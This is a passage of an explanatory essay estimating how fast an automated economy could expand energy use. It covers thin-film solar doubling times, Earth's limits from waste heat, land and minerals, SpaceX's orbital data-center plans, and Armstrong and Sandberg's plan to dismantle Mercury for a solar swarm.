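| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Making the panels and wires even lighter would help less and less. If the system in the last row took no energy to make apart from the energy in its factories, it would still take 8.6 days to double.

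The estimates so far leave out the time needed to ship materials. Most of the energy goes into materials that are shipped two or three times between the mine and the solar field, and each shipment may involve loading, transport and waiting. If each shipment took 12 days, the doubling time would still be between about ten days and a month for all four designs.

Delays are also the main reason Binder chose solar power over nuclear power. At the physical limit, solar, nuclear and fossil energy systems could all generate as much energy as it took to build them within days or weeks, but nuclear plants are large and slow to build. If a reactor took six months to build, an energy supply that doubled every 16 days would grow more than 2,000-fold in that time. To sustain that growth with nuclear power, builders would have to start work on enough reactors for an energy system thousands of times larger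 than the existing one.

Binder thinks fusion would probably have even longer delays. One reader of Forethought's work on the industrial explosion expects fusion to outperform solar power if there are many extremely capable AIs. For growth this fast, though, the AIs would have to invent a working reactor that robots could build in weeks. Fossil fuels avoid much of this problem but are finite, and burning them on this scale would release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide.

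### Why the whole economy would probably be slower

The 16-day doubling time is an upper limit on growth, based on only one industry. The energy needed to build power systems would not by itself stop the economy from doubling every 16 days, but something else might.

Limits of this kind can be very loose. In an economy that burns fossil fuels, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, which on its own would allow a growth rate of 9 a year, but Binder's maximum for the whole economy is only 1.15. An industry that can replace its own product quickly may still have to wait for steel, machines and buildings from other industries that are also expanding. In the solar economy, the limit from electricity (0.64) is close to the true maximum (0.48) only because electricity is so much slower than everything else. If lightweight solar power removed that bottleneck, the other industries would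 matter again.

Binder tested this by making energy free in the tables and leaving every other industry unchanged. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 to about 1.5, or a doubling every five and a half months. Better solar panels alone would therefore not let the economy double in weeks. For that, the industries that make machines, factories and robots would have to expand about ten times faster than present methods allow.

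This difference matters a great deal for a five-year forecast. At 16 days per doubling, reaching a thousand times today's energy use would take about 160 days from today's level, or about 16 months if the new industry started from a single 20-megawatt plant. At five and a half months per doubling, it would take over four and a half years even from today's level, which leaves almost no time for research and for building the first factories.

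Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, because he has estimated their energy and equipment needs in detail. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains and are harder to analyze from basic physics.

Long supply chains are a serious problem at this speed, and chips are a good example. Binder, who comments as djbinder, told the reader who suspected a shortage of advanced chips that an industry can make up for long lead times by expanding production. This works well if the economy doubles once a year. If a chip takes three months to make, manufacturers then have to start about 19% more chips than the economy needs at that moment. But if the economy doubles every 16 days, they have to start about 50 times as many as it needs. Growth that fast would probably require a quicker way to make chips as well as more factories.

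The construction times are also very optimistic. Forethought notes that a new factory now takes one to two years to build, and expects that building one within weeks would cost much more and would probably require significant new technology. Tesla took 168 days to build its Shanghai factory, at least five times as long as Binder allows for most plants here, although many of his would be much simpler than a car factory.

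A rough calculation suggests that solar power could still grow quickly if every plant took 168 days to build. Its doubling time would increase from 16 days to about 32. However, builders would have to start work on plants for an industry almost 40 times as large as the existing one. That might be possible for a while if the new industry were tiny and could borrow machines from the rest of the economy, but it is harder to imagine once the new industry makes up most of the economy.

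Binder's work has been criticized for showing what is possible but not how likely it is. That criticism is especially fair for the solar design, because there is no working system to compare it with. But the calculation does rule out one argument for slow growth, which is that a solar power system must always take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

### Testing the design's assumptions

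Perovskite has a long record of breaking down in use. As companies were preparing their first commercial panels, Crownhart reported in MIT Technology Review that some researchers doubted the material would be stable enough. Joseph Berry, who led perovskite research at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, said that as a scientist he had to admit, "I don't have the data."

Those companies wanted panels for rooftops and power plants, where buyers expect them to work for decades. Lasting one year is much easier. But Binder's film is protected only by plastic and very thin coatings, and it lies on the ground in the wind and dust.

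Early film failures would do little harm while growth was fast. If the film lasted only one month, about four-fifths of the film in use would be less than a month old anyway, because the system would be doubling every 13 days. Replacing the rest would increase the energy that goes into film by about a quarter and lengthen the doubling time by less than a day. This assumes that robots can replace the film as easily as they laid it.

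The film could also be less efficient than Binder hopes. The best perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but he needs about 25% from large sheets made quickly in factories. If the film's efficiency were only half that, the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 12, since the film is a small part of the total cost.

Efficiency is a poor guide to energy payback time, because a less efficient panel can have a shorter payback time if it takes much less energy to make. Argonne National Laboratory describes a study that compared two perovskite panels by the energy they took to make as well as the energy they produced. Fengqi You, who co-wrote it, warned that a panel with 11% efficiency isn't necessarily better than one with 9%.

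The batteries depend on a catalyst, made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, that helps oxygen react with the iron in the batteries. Researchers have run it for hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year, or nearly 9,000 hours. Binder considers this the biggest open question about the batteries. If the catalyst failed, the design would still work with simpler ones, but the batteries would return about 50% of their energy instead of 55%.

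The estimates for the factories are harder to check. Binder developed the system with help from Anthropic's Claude, using the model to work out the lightest plant that could perform each of 36 manufacturing steps and to estimate how long each plant would take to build. A language model could easily leave out equipment that an engineer would know to include, and nobody has built most of these plants in the form Claude describes.

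Binder compared the ten most important plants with their nearest equivalents in today's economy. Seven had break-even times up to six times shorter than their equivalents, and two had longer ones. The truck fleet's was 19 times shorter, partly because Binder assumes that the trucks run day and night. When he repeated the calculation with as much equipment as today's industries use, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32.

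A large error in these estimates would change the doubling time only moderately. If the factories took ten times as much energy to build as Binder assumes, C would be 1,540 instead of 154, and the doubling time would be about 31 days. The doubling time increases less than tenfold because slower growth gives each factory more time to make up for the energy used to build it. The result is therefore a fairly reliable estimate of how energy limits growth, even though many of the details are probably wrong.

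Replacing all the equipment every year would take surprisingly little energy. Once growth stopped, a system that took 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it would need about 3% of its output each year to replace itself, including its factories. Today's panels, which take one year to do the same and last 20 years, need about 5%, not counting batteries or long transmission lines.

The work and waste would be a bigger burden. Every year, robots would have to lift the old film over the whole area, recycle or dump it, and lay new film. An economy that had finished expanding would have good reason to switch to longer-lasting panels.

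### Algae, insects and the limits of nanotechnology

Living things already rebuild themselves faster than Binder's system could. A reader of Forethought's post objected that the payback time of solar panels would limit the growth of robot factories. Another reader replied that this was true of current panels, but that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year rather than a day or two, and cited duckweed, a small floating plant that can double about that quickly.

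The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. They are a better comparison for solar power than insects or bacteria that live on food, because algae collect their own energy from sunlight. But algae don't generate electricity, form large rigid structures or send energy to another city. Binder's system uses most of its energy budget for these jobs.

Growth that depends on food can also run into an energy shortage. One reader of Forethought's post suggested that AI could design insect-like creatures that double every two days and then merge into large biological robots. A thousand creatures of one milligram each could grow to the mass of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots in about 100 days. The arithmetic is right, since this takes about 50 doublings, but half of that mass would have to appear in the last two days. If living tissue contains about 5 megajoules per kilogram,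 the creatures' food would have to supply energy at a rate of at least 14 terawatts during those two days, or about 70% of humanity's total power use.

In its reply, Forethought instead objected that metamorphosis reshapes one animal and is not known to merge millions of them, and that larger, more sophisticated organisms tend to reproduce more slowly. Another reader thought that designing such creatures would require a superintelligent understanding of biology.

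Forethought originally described doubling times of days or weeks, based on animals such as fruit flies, as an upper bound on speed. A reader questioned whether evolution had found the fastest possible design, since machines can move faster than cheetahs. Forethought agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but added that machines able to rebuild an entire economy might double more slowly than fruit flies.

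Energy payback gives a firmer limit than comparisons with animals. Forethought started one calculation with a robot population that doubles in a year, then extrapolated historical learning curves over a billionfold increase in its size. The doubling time fell to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fell. Forethought warned that factories and other equipment might not improve as fast. Energy payback also rules out a doubling time of less than a second for anything that runs on solar power. Binder's film would need almost nine hours to generate the energy used to make it, even if every material in it took only the thermodynamic minimum.

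Molecular nanotechnology would face much the same limits if it had to supply electricity at night or far from the panels. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and making its materials means breaking and forming bonds of similar strength. Tiny machines could assemble the battery more precisely, but they couldn't make those bonds hold much more energy. Transmission would also require enough metal to carry current over long distances. Binder therefore expects a nanotechnological economy with storage and transmission to take weeks to double, as his own design would.

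The limit is much weaker if nanomachines use sunlight where it falls and work only during the day. They would need no batteries or transmission lines, so the energy needed to build the system would go mainly into the light-absorbing film. Binder says energy requirements alone can't rule out a doubling time of several days for that kind of economy. This arrangement would suit machines that only make more machines, but it would work poorly for a data center that has to run through the night.

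## Heat, land and minerals as limits on Earth

Even if a solar power system could double every few weeks, it could not do so for long on Earth. The planet receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 8,700 times the 20 terawatts humanity now uses. But clouds and air stop almost half of it before it reaches the surface, most of the surface is ocean, and panels turn only part of the light into electricity. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with his thin solar film would supply about 6,000 terawatts.

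At the film's average output of 40 watts per square meter, a thousandfold increase in energy use would take 500 million square kilometers of film, nearly the area of the whole planet, including oceans. Even with two-layer panels at their theoretical maximum efficiency of about 46%, covering all land would supply about 11,000 terawatts, which is just over the Type I level but still short of a thousandfold increase.

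Solar film would compete for land with people, crops and forests. Supplying 1,000 terawatts would take about 17% of Earth's land, or nearly three times the area of the Sahara, not counting the extra film needed to offset losses in batteries and wires. Nuclear reactors would need far less land but face a different limit.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first drives a motor, lights a room or runs a computer. Spread over the Earth's surface, today's energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square meter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with the 2.7 watts per square meter that human greenhouse gas emissions add. Waste heat therefore has almost no effect on the global climate now, but it would if energy use grew 50-fold. The Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10^14 square meters, so

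1,000 terawatts: 10^15 / (5.1 × 10^14) ≈ 2 watts per square meter

10,000 terawatts: 10^16 / (5.1 × 10^14) ≈ 20 watts per square meter

Converting these figures to temperatures requires an assumption about how sensitive the climate is. A common estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or 0.8°C per watt. Balbi and Lingam use a simpler formula, in which the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away:

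warming = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here Q is the added heat in watts per square meter, 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, also in watts per square meter. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapor, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore think its results are probably too low.

| Added heat | Watts per square meter | Warming without feedbacks | Warming at 0.8°C per watt | Compared with doubled carbon dioxide |
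|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (today) | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C | 1% |
| 1,000 terawatts | 2 | 0.6°C | 1.6°C | About half |
| 10,000 terawatts (Type I) | 20 | 6°C | 16°C | 5 times |
| 20,000 terawatts (1,000 times today) | 39 | 11°C | 31°C | 11 times |

The higher temperatures in the last two rows are very rough, because nobody knows whether the climate would respond in proportion to so much heat. But even the lower ones would be disastrous. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12°C could make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals. At 0.8°C per watt per square metre, about 3,800 terawatts of added heat would eventually warm the planet by 6°C, and about 7,600 terawatts would warm it by 12°C.

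In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) suggest that people could survive 12°C of warming by living entirely in climate-controlled habitats. These habitats would not help wild animals or outdoor crops.

The full warming would take time, because the ocean absorbs a lot of heat. If the extra heat first went into the top 70 meters of the ocean, 20 watts per square meter would warm that layer by about 3°C in the first year. An industry could therefore exceed a safe level of heat output for a few months without doing much damage, but not for several years.

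Published work on this problem usually assumes much slower growth. Balbi and Lingam start in 1800, when people used about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, and let energy use grow by 1%, 2% or 3% annually. They find that an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years after such growth begins. The most extreme danger they consider is about 42°C of warming, at which a planet could start losing its oceans to space. By their formula, that much warming would take roughly 88,000 terawatts, or 12 doublings of today's energy use. Those doublings would take 420 years at 2% annual growth, but 12 years if energy use doubled every year.

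### How the heat depends on the energy source

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and solar power beamed from orbit brings in sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth. All the energy these sources release on Earth or deliver to it becomes extra heat. A reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat for every watt of electricity it supplies. Beamed power adds less heat per watt supplied, because the collectors lose most of their waste heat in space.

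Solar panels on the ground use light that was going to reach the Earth anyway. If a panel is exactly as dark as the ground it covers, it adds no heat to the planet, since the electricity only warms a factory instead of the soil. Most panels are darker than the ground, though, so they absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. The extra heat for each watt of electricity is

(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / efficiency

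Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power would add at most about 30% as much heat as the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy, but they assume panels that turn all the light they absorb into usable energy. Binder's film delivers only about 20% of the sunlight that falls on it as electricity. If the film reflects 10% of the light, each watt of electricity adds 0.5 watts of heat on fairly dark land that reflects 20%, and 1.25 watts on bright desert that reflects 35%. Film in a desert would then heat the planet more per watt than beamed power does, though still much less than a fission reactor.

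If land reflects about 25% of sunlight on average, covering all of it with film would add about 4,500 terawatts of heat, enough for 7°C of warming. Builders could offset some of this by making other surfaces paler, but that gets harder as the film covers more of the land.

### Minerals

Binder also calculated how much of each element his solar power system would need. He compared the totals with reserves, which are deposits that miners could profitably extract now, and with resources, which also include deposits that might become worth mining later. The table's figures are in millions of tonnes.

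| Element | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | 6,000 terawatts (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | At most 0.19 | No figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | No figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | At least 2,000 |
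| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | At least 260,000 |

Cesium and iodine, both used in the light-absorbing perovskite, would run short first, before the system reached 100 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, although extracting it would cost more. Cesium is harder to find, but Binder thinks perovskite recipes without it should be possible.

By 1,000 terawatts, the system would need more tin and nickel than present reserves contain. The tin is in a very thin layer that carries electrons out of the perovskite. Some other perovskite cells use titanium dioxide for this layer instead. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, so an industry that worked only in daylight would need very little of it.

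Copper is probably the most serious shortage, because the design uses so much of it in cables and converters. By Binder's own figures, copper demand would exceed the listed resources at about 1,700 terawatts, when film covers less than a third of the land, although he expects copper to run short only after film covers most of it. Aluminum is far more abundant and could replace much of the copper if engineers made the wires thicker.

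Mines would also have to produce much faster. Going from 500 to 1,000 terawatts would take about 440 million tonnes of copper, or 19 years of current mine output. Afterwards, builders would have to replace the equipment every year. If recycling lost 5% of the copper each time, a 1,000-terawatt system would need about 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly twice what mines now produce. These totals exclude the metal in the robots, vehicles and factories that would use the electricity.

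Poorer ores would not slow growth much at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron about 1.5 times as much. This would lower the economy's maximum growth rate by about 0.02 a year, from 0.79, because mining is only about 1% of output. The estimate does not cover the later doublings, when the totals in the table become very large.

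### Fossil fuels during early growth

Fossil fuels limit growth more than metals do. People have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas extraction took ten times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.41. The same change in copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining would lower it only to 0.77.

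Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would badly damage the climate. An automated economy might still start with fossil fuels, because they allow faster growth than today's alternatives. Binder's 11-month doubling time would lengthen to about 17 months with nuclear power and about 18 months with ordinary solar panels and batteries.

The carbon cost of starting this way depends on when the economy switches. People now emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. Suppose energy use doubled every year with the same mix of fuels, and each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 0.45°C, a standard estimate:

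- Reaching four times today's energy use would take two years and emit about 160 billion tonnes, for less than 0.1°C of warming.
- Reaching 1,000 terawatts would take about five and a half years and emit 2,700 billion tonnes, for 1.2°C of warming.

Staying at 1,000 terawatts on fossil fuels would then add almost another 0.9°C of warming every year. This could not last long, because the expansion would already have burned about three-quarters of the carbon in present fossil fuel reserves. Fossil fuels could therefore power the first two doublings with limited harm if the economy then stopped burning them, but they could not power most of a thousandfold expansion.

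### Projections from past energy use

Other researchers have estimated when humanity will reach Type I by extending past trends, without assuming any effect from AGI. The 2371 date mentioned earlier comes from *Avoiding the Great Filter* (2022), by Jiang, Feng and colleagues. They assume that fossil fuel use peaks in 2030 and falls to about 1% of that peak by 2050. Renewable energy keeps growing at its historical average of 2.17% a year, which doubles it every 32 years. Nuclear power grows 3.24% a year until 2050, when it supplies half as much energy as renewables. Phasing out fossil fuels lowers total energy use before growth resumes, so reaching Type I takes about 350 years. Centauri Dreams reports that the team considers even this date optimistic.

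*2060* (2022) criticizes an earlier forecast for fitting a single trend line to an energy system whose sources have very different prospects. Modeling each source separately avoids this problem, but the projected date for reaching Type I still depends heavily on the growth rate. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) sets Type I at 2.1 × 10^16 watts, about 1,000 times today's energy use. Its dates for reaching that level at different growth rates are 2209, 2390 and 6498.

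A more recent projection, *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025), is hard to trust. It predicts that humanity will reach Type I, which it defines as 2.03 × 10^17 watts, by about 2271. With the same growth rate for nuclear power, energy use in its simulation reaches the usual threshold of 10^16 watts in about 2636. Energy use cannot pass the higher level 365 years before the lower one, so at least one date must be wrong.

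Past growth in energy production may not have been exponential. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) finds that a straight line fits the past six decades very well. Energy use rose by about 0.25 terawatts a year over that period, and at that pace reaching Type I would take about 40,000 years.

These projections differ from the automated-industry models almost entirely because of the doubling time. The nine doublings to Type I take about 310 years at 2% annual growth, but nine years at one doubling a year. All historical energy data come from economies in which machines could not make more workers, so the trend is little help in predicting how fast an economy would grow if they could. It is much more useful for predicting growth if full automation never arrives.

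### How many doublings fit on Earth

| Energy use | Doublings from today | What happens at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | 2.3 | Solar film needs more cesium and iodine than present reserves contain |
| 1,000 terawatts | 5.6 | Film covers 17% of land, or heat from other sources causes about 1.6°C of warming |
| 1,700 terawatts | 6.4 | Film needs more copper than the listed resources contain |
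| 6,000 terawatts | 8.2 | Film covers all land |
| 10,000 terawatts | 9 | Heat from fusion, fission or beamed power causes 6 to 16°C of warming |
| 20,000 terawatts | 10 | Film covers the whole planet, or heat from other sources causes 11 to 31°C of warming |

About six doublings fit on Earth if people want to keep most of the land and roughly the present climate. Eight or nine may be physically possible, but they would leave little room for anything except industry. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so roughly the last four would have to happen in space.

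The main way around the heat limit is to block some sunlight. Offsetting 20 watts per square meter would require blocking about 8% of it, with at least 10 million square kilometers of shades in space. Building those would require a large space industry.

How soon growth reaches these limits depends on the doubling time. If energy use doubled every 16 days, the six doublings would take about three months, and a five-year forecast would depend mostly on how quickly industry could move off the planet. If energy use doubled once a year, the six doublings would take six years, so growth would not reach Earth's limits within the five-year forecast.

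## Collecting sunlight in space, from orbital data centers to a Dyson swarm

After about six doublings of energy use, further growth would have to move into space, where collectors take up no land and their waste heat does not warm the Earth. Companies are already trying to move data centers, which use a lot of power, into orbit. An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites that runs AI chips on solar power and sends the results to the ground.

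On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to one million data center satellites, under the name Starmind. People have launched about 28,000 satellites since 1957, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Each Starmind satellite will carry an average computing load of 175 kilowatts, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026). A million of them would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average power used by all of today's data centers combined but less than 1% of the 20 terawatts that humanity uses.

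The license requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all one million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The company hopes to make its first launch in late 2027. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that Google, Blue Origin and several startups have similar plans. The startup Starcloud ran an advanced AI chip in orbit in late 2025, and Google did so in October 2026.

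### What launches would have to cost

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates when orbital data centers would make economic sense. Their main attraction is energy. A satellite that orbits above the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, so its panels produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on the ground. SpaceX claims more than five times, and The Straits Times gives eight, which is possible only if the panels on the ground are in a fairly cloudy place.

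Whether this advantage pays for the launch depends on SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, and on how often each of its two stages can fly.

| Launch price per kilogram | How Starship could reach it | What Forethought expects at that price |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Today's price, with other rockets | Orbit is too expensive |
| $250 | SpaceX reuses the booster but not the upper stage | Power in orbit costs the same as round-the-clock off-grid power on the ground |
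| $100 | Both stages fly about 10 times | A whole data center costs about the same in either place |
| $50 | Both stages fly about 25 times | Power in orbit is cheaper than any source on the ground |

Forethought estimates that if launches cost $100 per kilogram, a one-gigawatt orbital data center would cost $35 billion over five years, compared with $36.8 billion for the cheapest version on the ground. Chips account for $25.6 billion of each total, so even free launches would not make computing in orbit dramatically cheaper.

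When Forethought published its estimates in May, SpaceX had never recovered an upper stage for reuse. It caught one for the first time on November 14, after an orbital flight (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). SpaceX called off its attempt to catch the booster on the same mission (*SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test*). The catch removes one of the main doubts about Starship, but a price of $100 also requires flying each upper stage about ten times without expensive heat shield repairs.

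Cooling is less of a problem than many people assume. There is no air in orbit to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought calculates that thin carbon-fiber panels running at 20 to 40°C could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Cooling would then make up only 2% to 5% of the total cost. Nobody has flown such radiators at this scale. If engineers could only match the space station's design, and launches cost $250 per kilogram, cooling would add over $8 billion per gigawatt.

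Chip failures are a bigger worry. About 9% of the chips in one of Meta's large clusters failed per year, and technicians replaced them. Nobody can do that in orbit yet. At the same failure rate, a satellite would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years, while still carrying the panels and radiators for the dead chips. Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest AI models, so Forethought expects orbital data centers mostly to run models that are already trained.

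Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but that much or even most of the new computing built during the 2030s could plausibly go there. In its slow scenario, SpaceX makes about 1,100 launches in 2031 and puts 4 gigawatts into orbit. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are operating in orbit by the end of 2030. Both scenarios assume that transformative AI has not arrived, and both require regulators to allow far more launches than the 145 Starship flights a year permitted in May.

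*The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that SpaceX has a much larger target of 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, or nearly 11,000 a year. The company's record is 165 orbital launches in one year. Deploying the full Starmind constellation would take about 48,000 launches at 3.7 megawatts per launch, the figure that Forethought's slow scenario implies. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining the constellation would then take almost 10,000 launches a year.

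### SpaceX and the Kardashev scale

SpaceX describes these plans in terms of the Kardashev scale. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling its constellation the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, describes Type II as the stage that continuous innovation would ultimately lead to, but gives no date.

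Starmind would be a very small first step. The Sun's output is about two quadrillion times Starmind's 175 gigawatts, so matching it would take another 51 doublings. On Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, the whole constellation would raise humanity's rating of 0.73 by about 0.0004.

SpaceX's longer-term plans are more relevant to large-scale energy harvesting. Phillips (2026) reports in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* that the company envisions factories on the Moon and a satellite constellation using around a petawatt, 50 times humanity's present energy use. SpaceX admits that this depends on technologies that do not exist yet, such as a lunar mass driver, which would accelerate cargo along an electromagnetic track and launch it into space without a rocket.

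### Why the material would have to come from elsewhere

A simple mass estimate shows why SpaceX wants to build on the Moon. The lightest solar array that Forethought considers weighs 1.19 kilograms per square meter and produces 189 watts per kilogram near the Earth. Producing 1,000 times humanity's present energy use would therefore take

2 × 10^16 watts / 189 watts per kilogram ≈ 1.06 × 10^14 kilograms

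or about 106 billion tonnes. By March 2026, SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in its entire history. If it met its target of 30 launches a day, with 100 tonnes on each, it would launch 1.1 million tonnes a year, and the job would take about 97,000 years. Finishing in five years would take about 580,000 launches a day.

The difficulty is building and flying so many rockets, and making the methane and the arrays, rather than supplying the energy. Starship burns about 30 tonnes of propellant for each tonne it delivers, and roughly a fifth of that propellant is methane. An array in orbit would take about three weeks to produce as much energy as was in the methane used to launch it.

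Capturing a noticeable fraction of the Sun's light would take far more material, even close to the Sun, where the light is stronger. A sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square meters. Covering 1% of it with the same arrays would take 5 × 10^17 tonnes, or about 460 billion years of launches at SpaceX's target rate. Sheets as light as Binder's solar film, at 100 grams per square meter, would still take almost 40 billion years to launch.

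The science video channel Kurzgesagt puts the mass of a complete swarm at about 10^20 tonnes and concludes that builders would have to take apart most of a planet. The possible sources differ in how much material they have, how hard it is to lift, and how much sunlight is available to power the lifting.

| Source | Mass (tonnes) | Energy to escape its gravity (megajoules per kilogram) | Sunlight compared with Earth's orbit |
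|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^21 | 63 | 1 |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10^19 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^18 | Almost none | About 1/7 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^20 | 9 | 6.7 |

The Moon is the obvious first source of material for solar collectors. It is three days from Earth, its gravity is weak, and it has no atmosphere to slow cargo launched by a mass driver. It could easily supply enough material for a thousandfold increase in energy use, but not for a swarm as heavy as the one Kurzgesagt describes. The asteroid belt has even less material than the Moon. Mercury has enough for the whole swarm and is close to the Sun.

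### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how long it would take. They wanted to show that a civilization could send probes to every reachable galaxy with about six hours of the Sun's output, so they had to explain how anyone could collect that much energy. Their plan has four steps, which automated machines repeat:

1. The machines build one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square meter, and the panels turn a third of it into usable power, for a total of 3 gigawatts.
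2. A tenth of this power drives electromagnetic launchers. At nine megajoules per kilogram, they can throw 33 kilograms of material into space every second. The other nine-tenths goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost.
3. Factories turn half of the material into collectors that weigh 3.92 kilograms per square meter. Making the collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.
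4. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where it drives more mining and more launchers.

In its first five years, the original square kilometer of panels can power the launch of enough material for about 670 square kilometers of collectors. Once those start working, they can power the launch of hundreds of times as much. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. On their assumptions, the final batch would take another five years to become working collectors.

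The five years in this plan is a delay, though Kokotajlo's faster versions treated it as a doubling time. Six doublings would turn one square kilometer of collectors into only 64 square kilometers, while a complete swarm needs about 42 quadrillion, or 55 doublings. Once the process is running smoothly, collector area doubles about every eight and a half months.

The energy needed to dismantle Mercury seems enormous until one compares it with the Sun's output. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules:

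1.8 × 10^30 joules / 3.8 × 10^26 watts ≈ 4,700 seconds

That is just under 80 minutes of the Sun's full output, if builders could capture and use all of it. Because only a third of the light becomes power and a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, the job would take about 40 hours of full output. The first 3-gigawatt array would need about 190 trillion years to lift the same material by itself. Nearly all of the schedule therefore goes into expanding from the first array to the full swarm.

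### Which assumption matters most

A simplified version of this model assumes that lifting material off Mercury always takes nine megajoules per kilogram, although the energy needed would fall as the planet shrank. Under this assumption, dismantling Mercury takes 36 years instead of 31. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the plan | Years to reach 1,000 times today's energy use | Years until Mercury is gone |
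|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 36 |
| Starting array 1,000 times larger | 11 | 29 |
| Ten times as much collector area from the same energy | 13 | 24 |
| One-tenth as much collector area from the same energy | 28 | 59 |
| Delay of ten years | 32 | 63 |
| Delay of six months | 2.8 | 6 |
| Delay of one month | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The delay between digging up material and using it as a working collector affects the timeline far more than any other assumption. Making the delay ten times shorter saves 30 years, while getting ten times as much collector area from each unit of energy saves only 12. Armstrong and Sandberg could be badly wrong about efficiencies without changing the conclusion much, but they give little justification for assuming a five-year delay, beyond noting that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day year.

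Correcting the treatment of the delay changes Kokotajlo's three-year estimate to about six years and his six-month estimate to about 21 months. The total time does not fall in proportion to the delay, because a shorter cycle also gives each generation of collectors less time to launch the next one.

The original plan is too slow to matter for a forecast about the first five years after AGI. Even if machines start digging on the first day, the first new collectors begin working only at the end of the fifth year. If that delay were six months, energy use could increase a thousandfold within the five years, as long as research, the trip to Mercury and building the first plant took no more than about two years in total.

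Builders could also use much less material. Armstrong and Sandberg got 3.92 kilograms per square meter by spreading half of Mercury's mass over the whole sphere, enough for an iron sheet half a millimeter thick. They think a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on a stiffer frame is more likely. The film for a complete swarm would take about 0.1% of Mercury's mass, although the frames, engines and solar cells would add to this.

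### Waste heat on Mercury

In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman admires Armstrong and Sandberg's approach but criticizes their account of taking the planet apart. The most serious problem is probably heat. They mention that Mercury's core would be difficult to cool, and suggest that its heat might help power the project, but their calculation puts no limit on how much heat the planet can shed.

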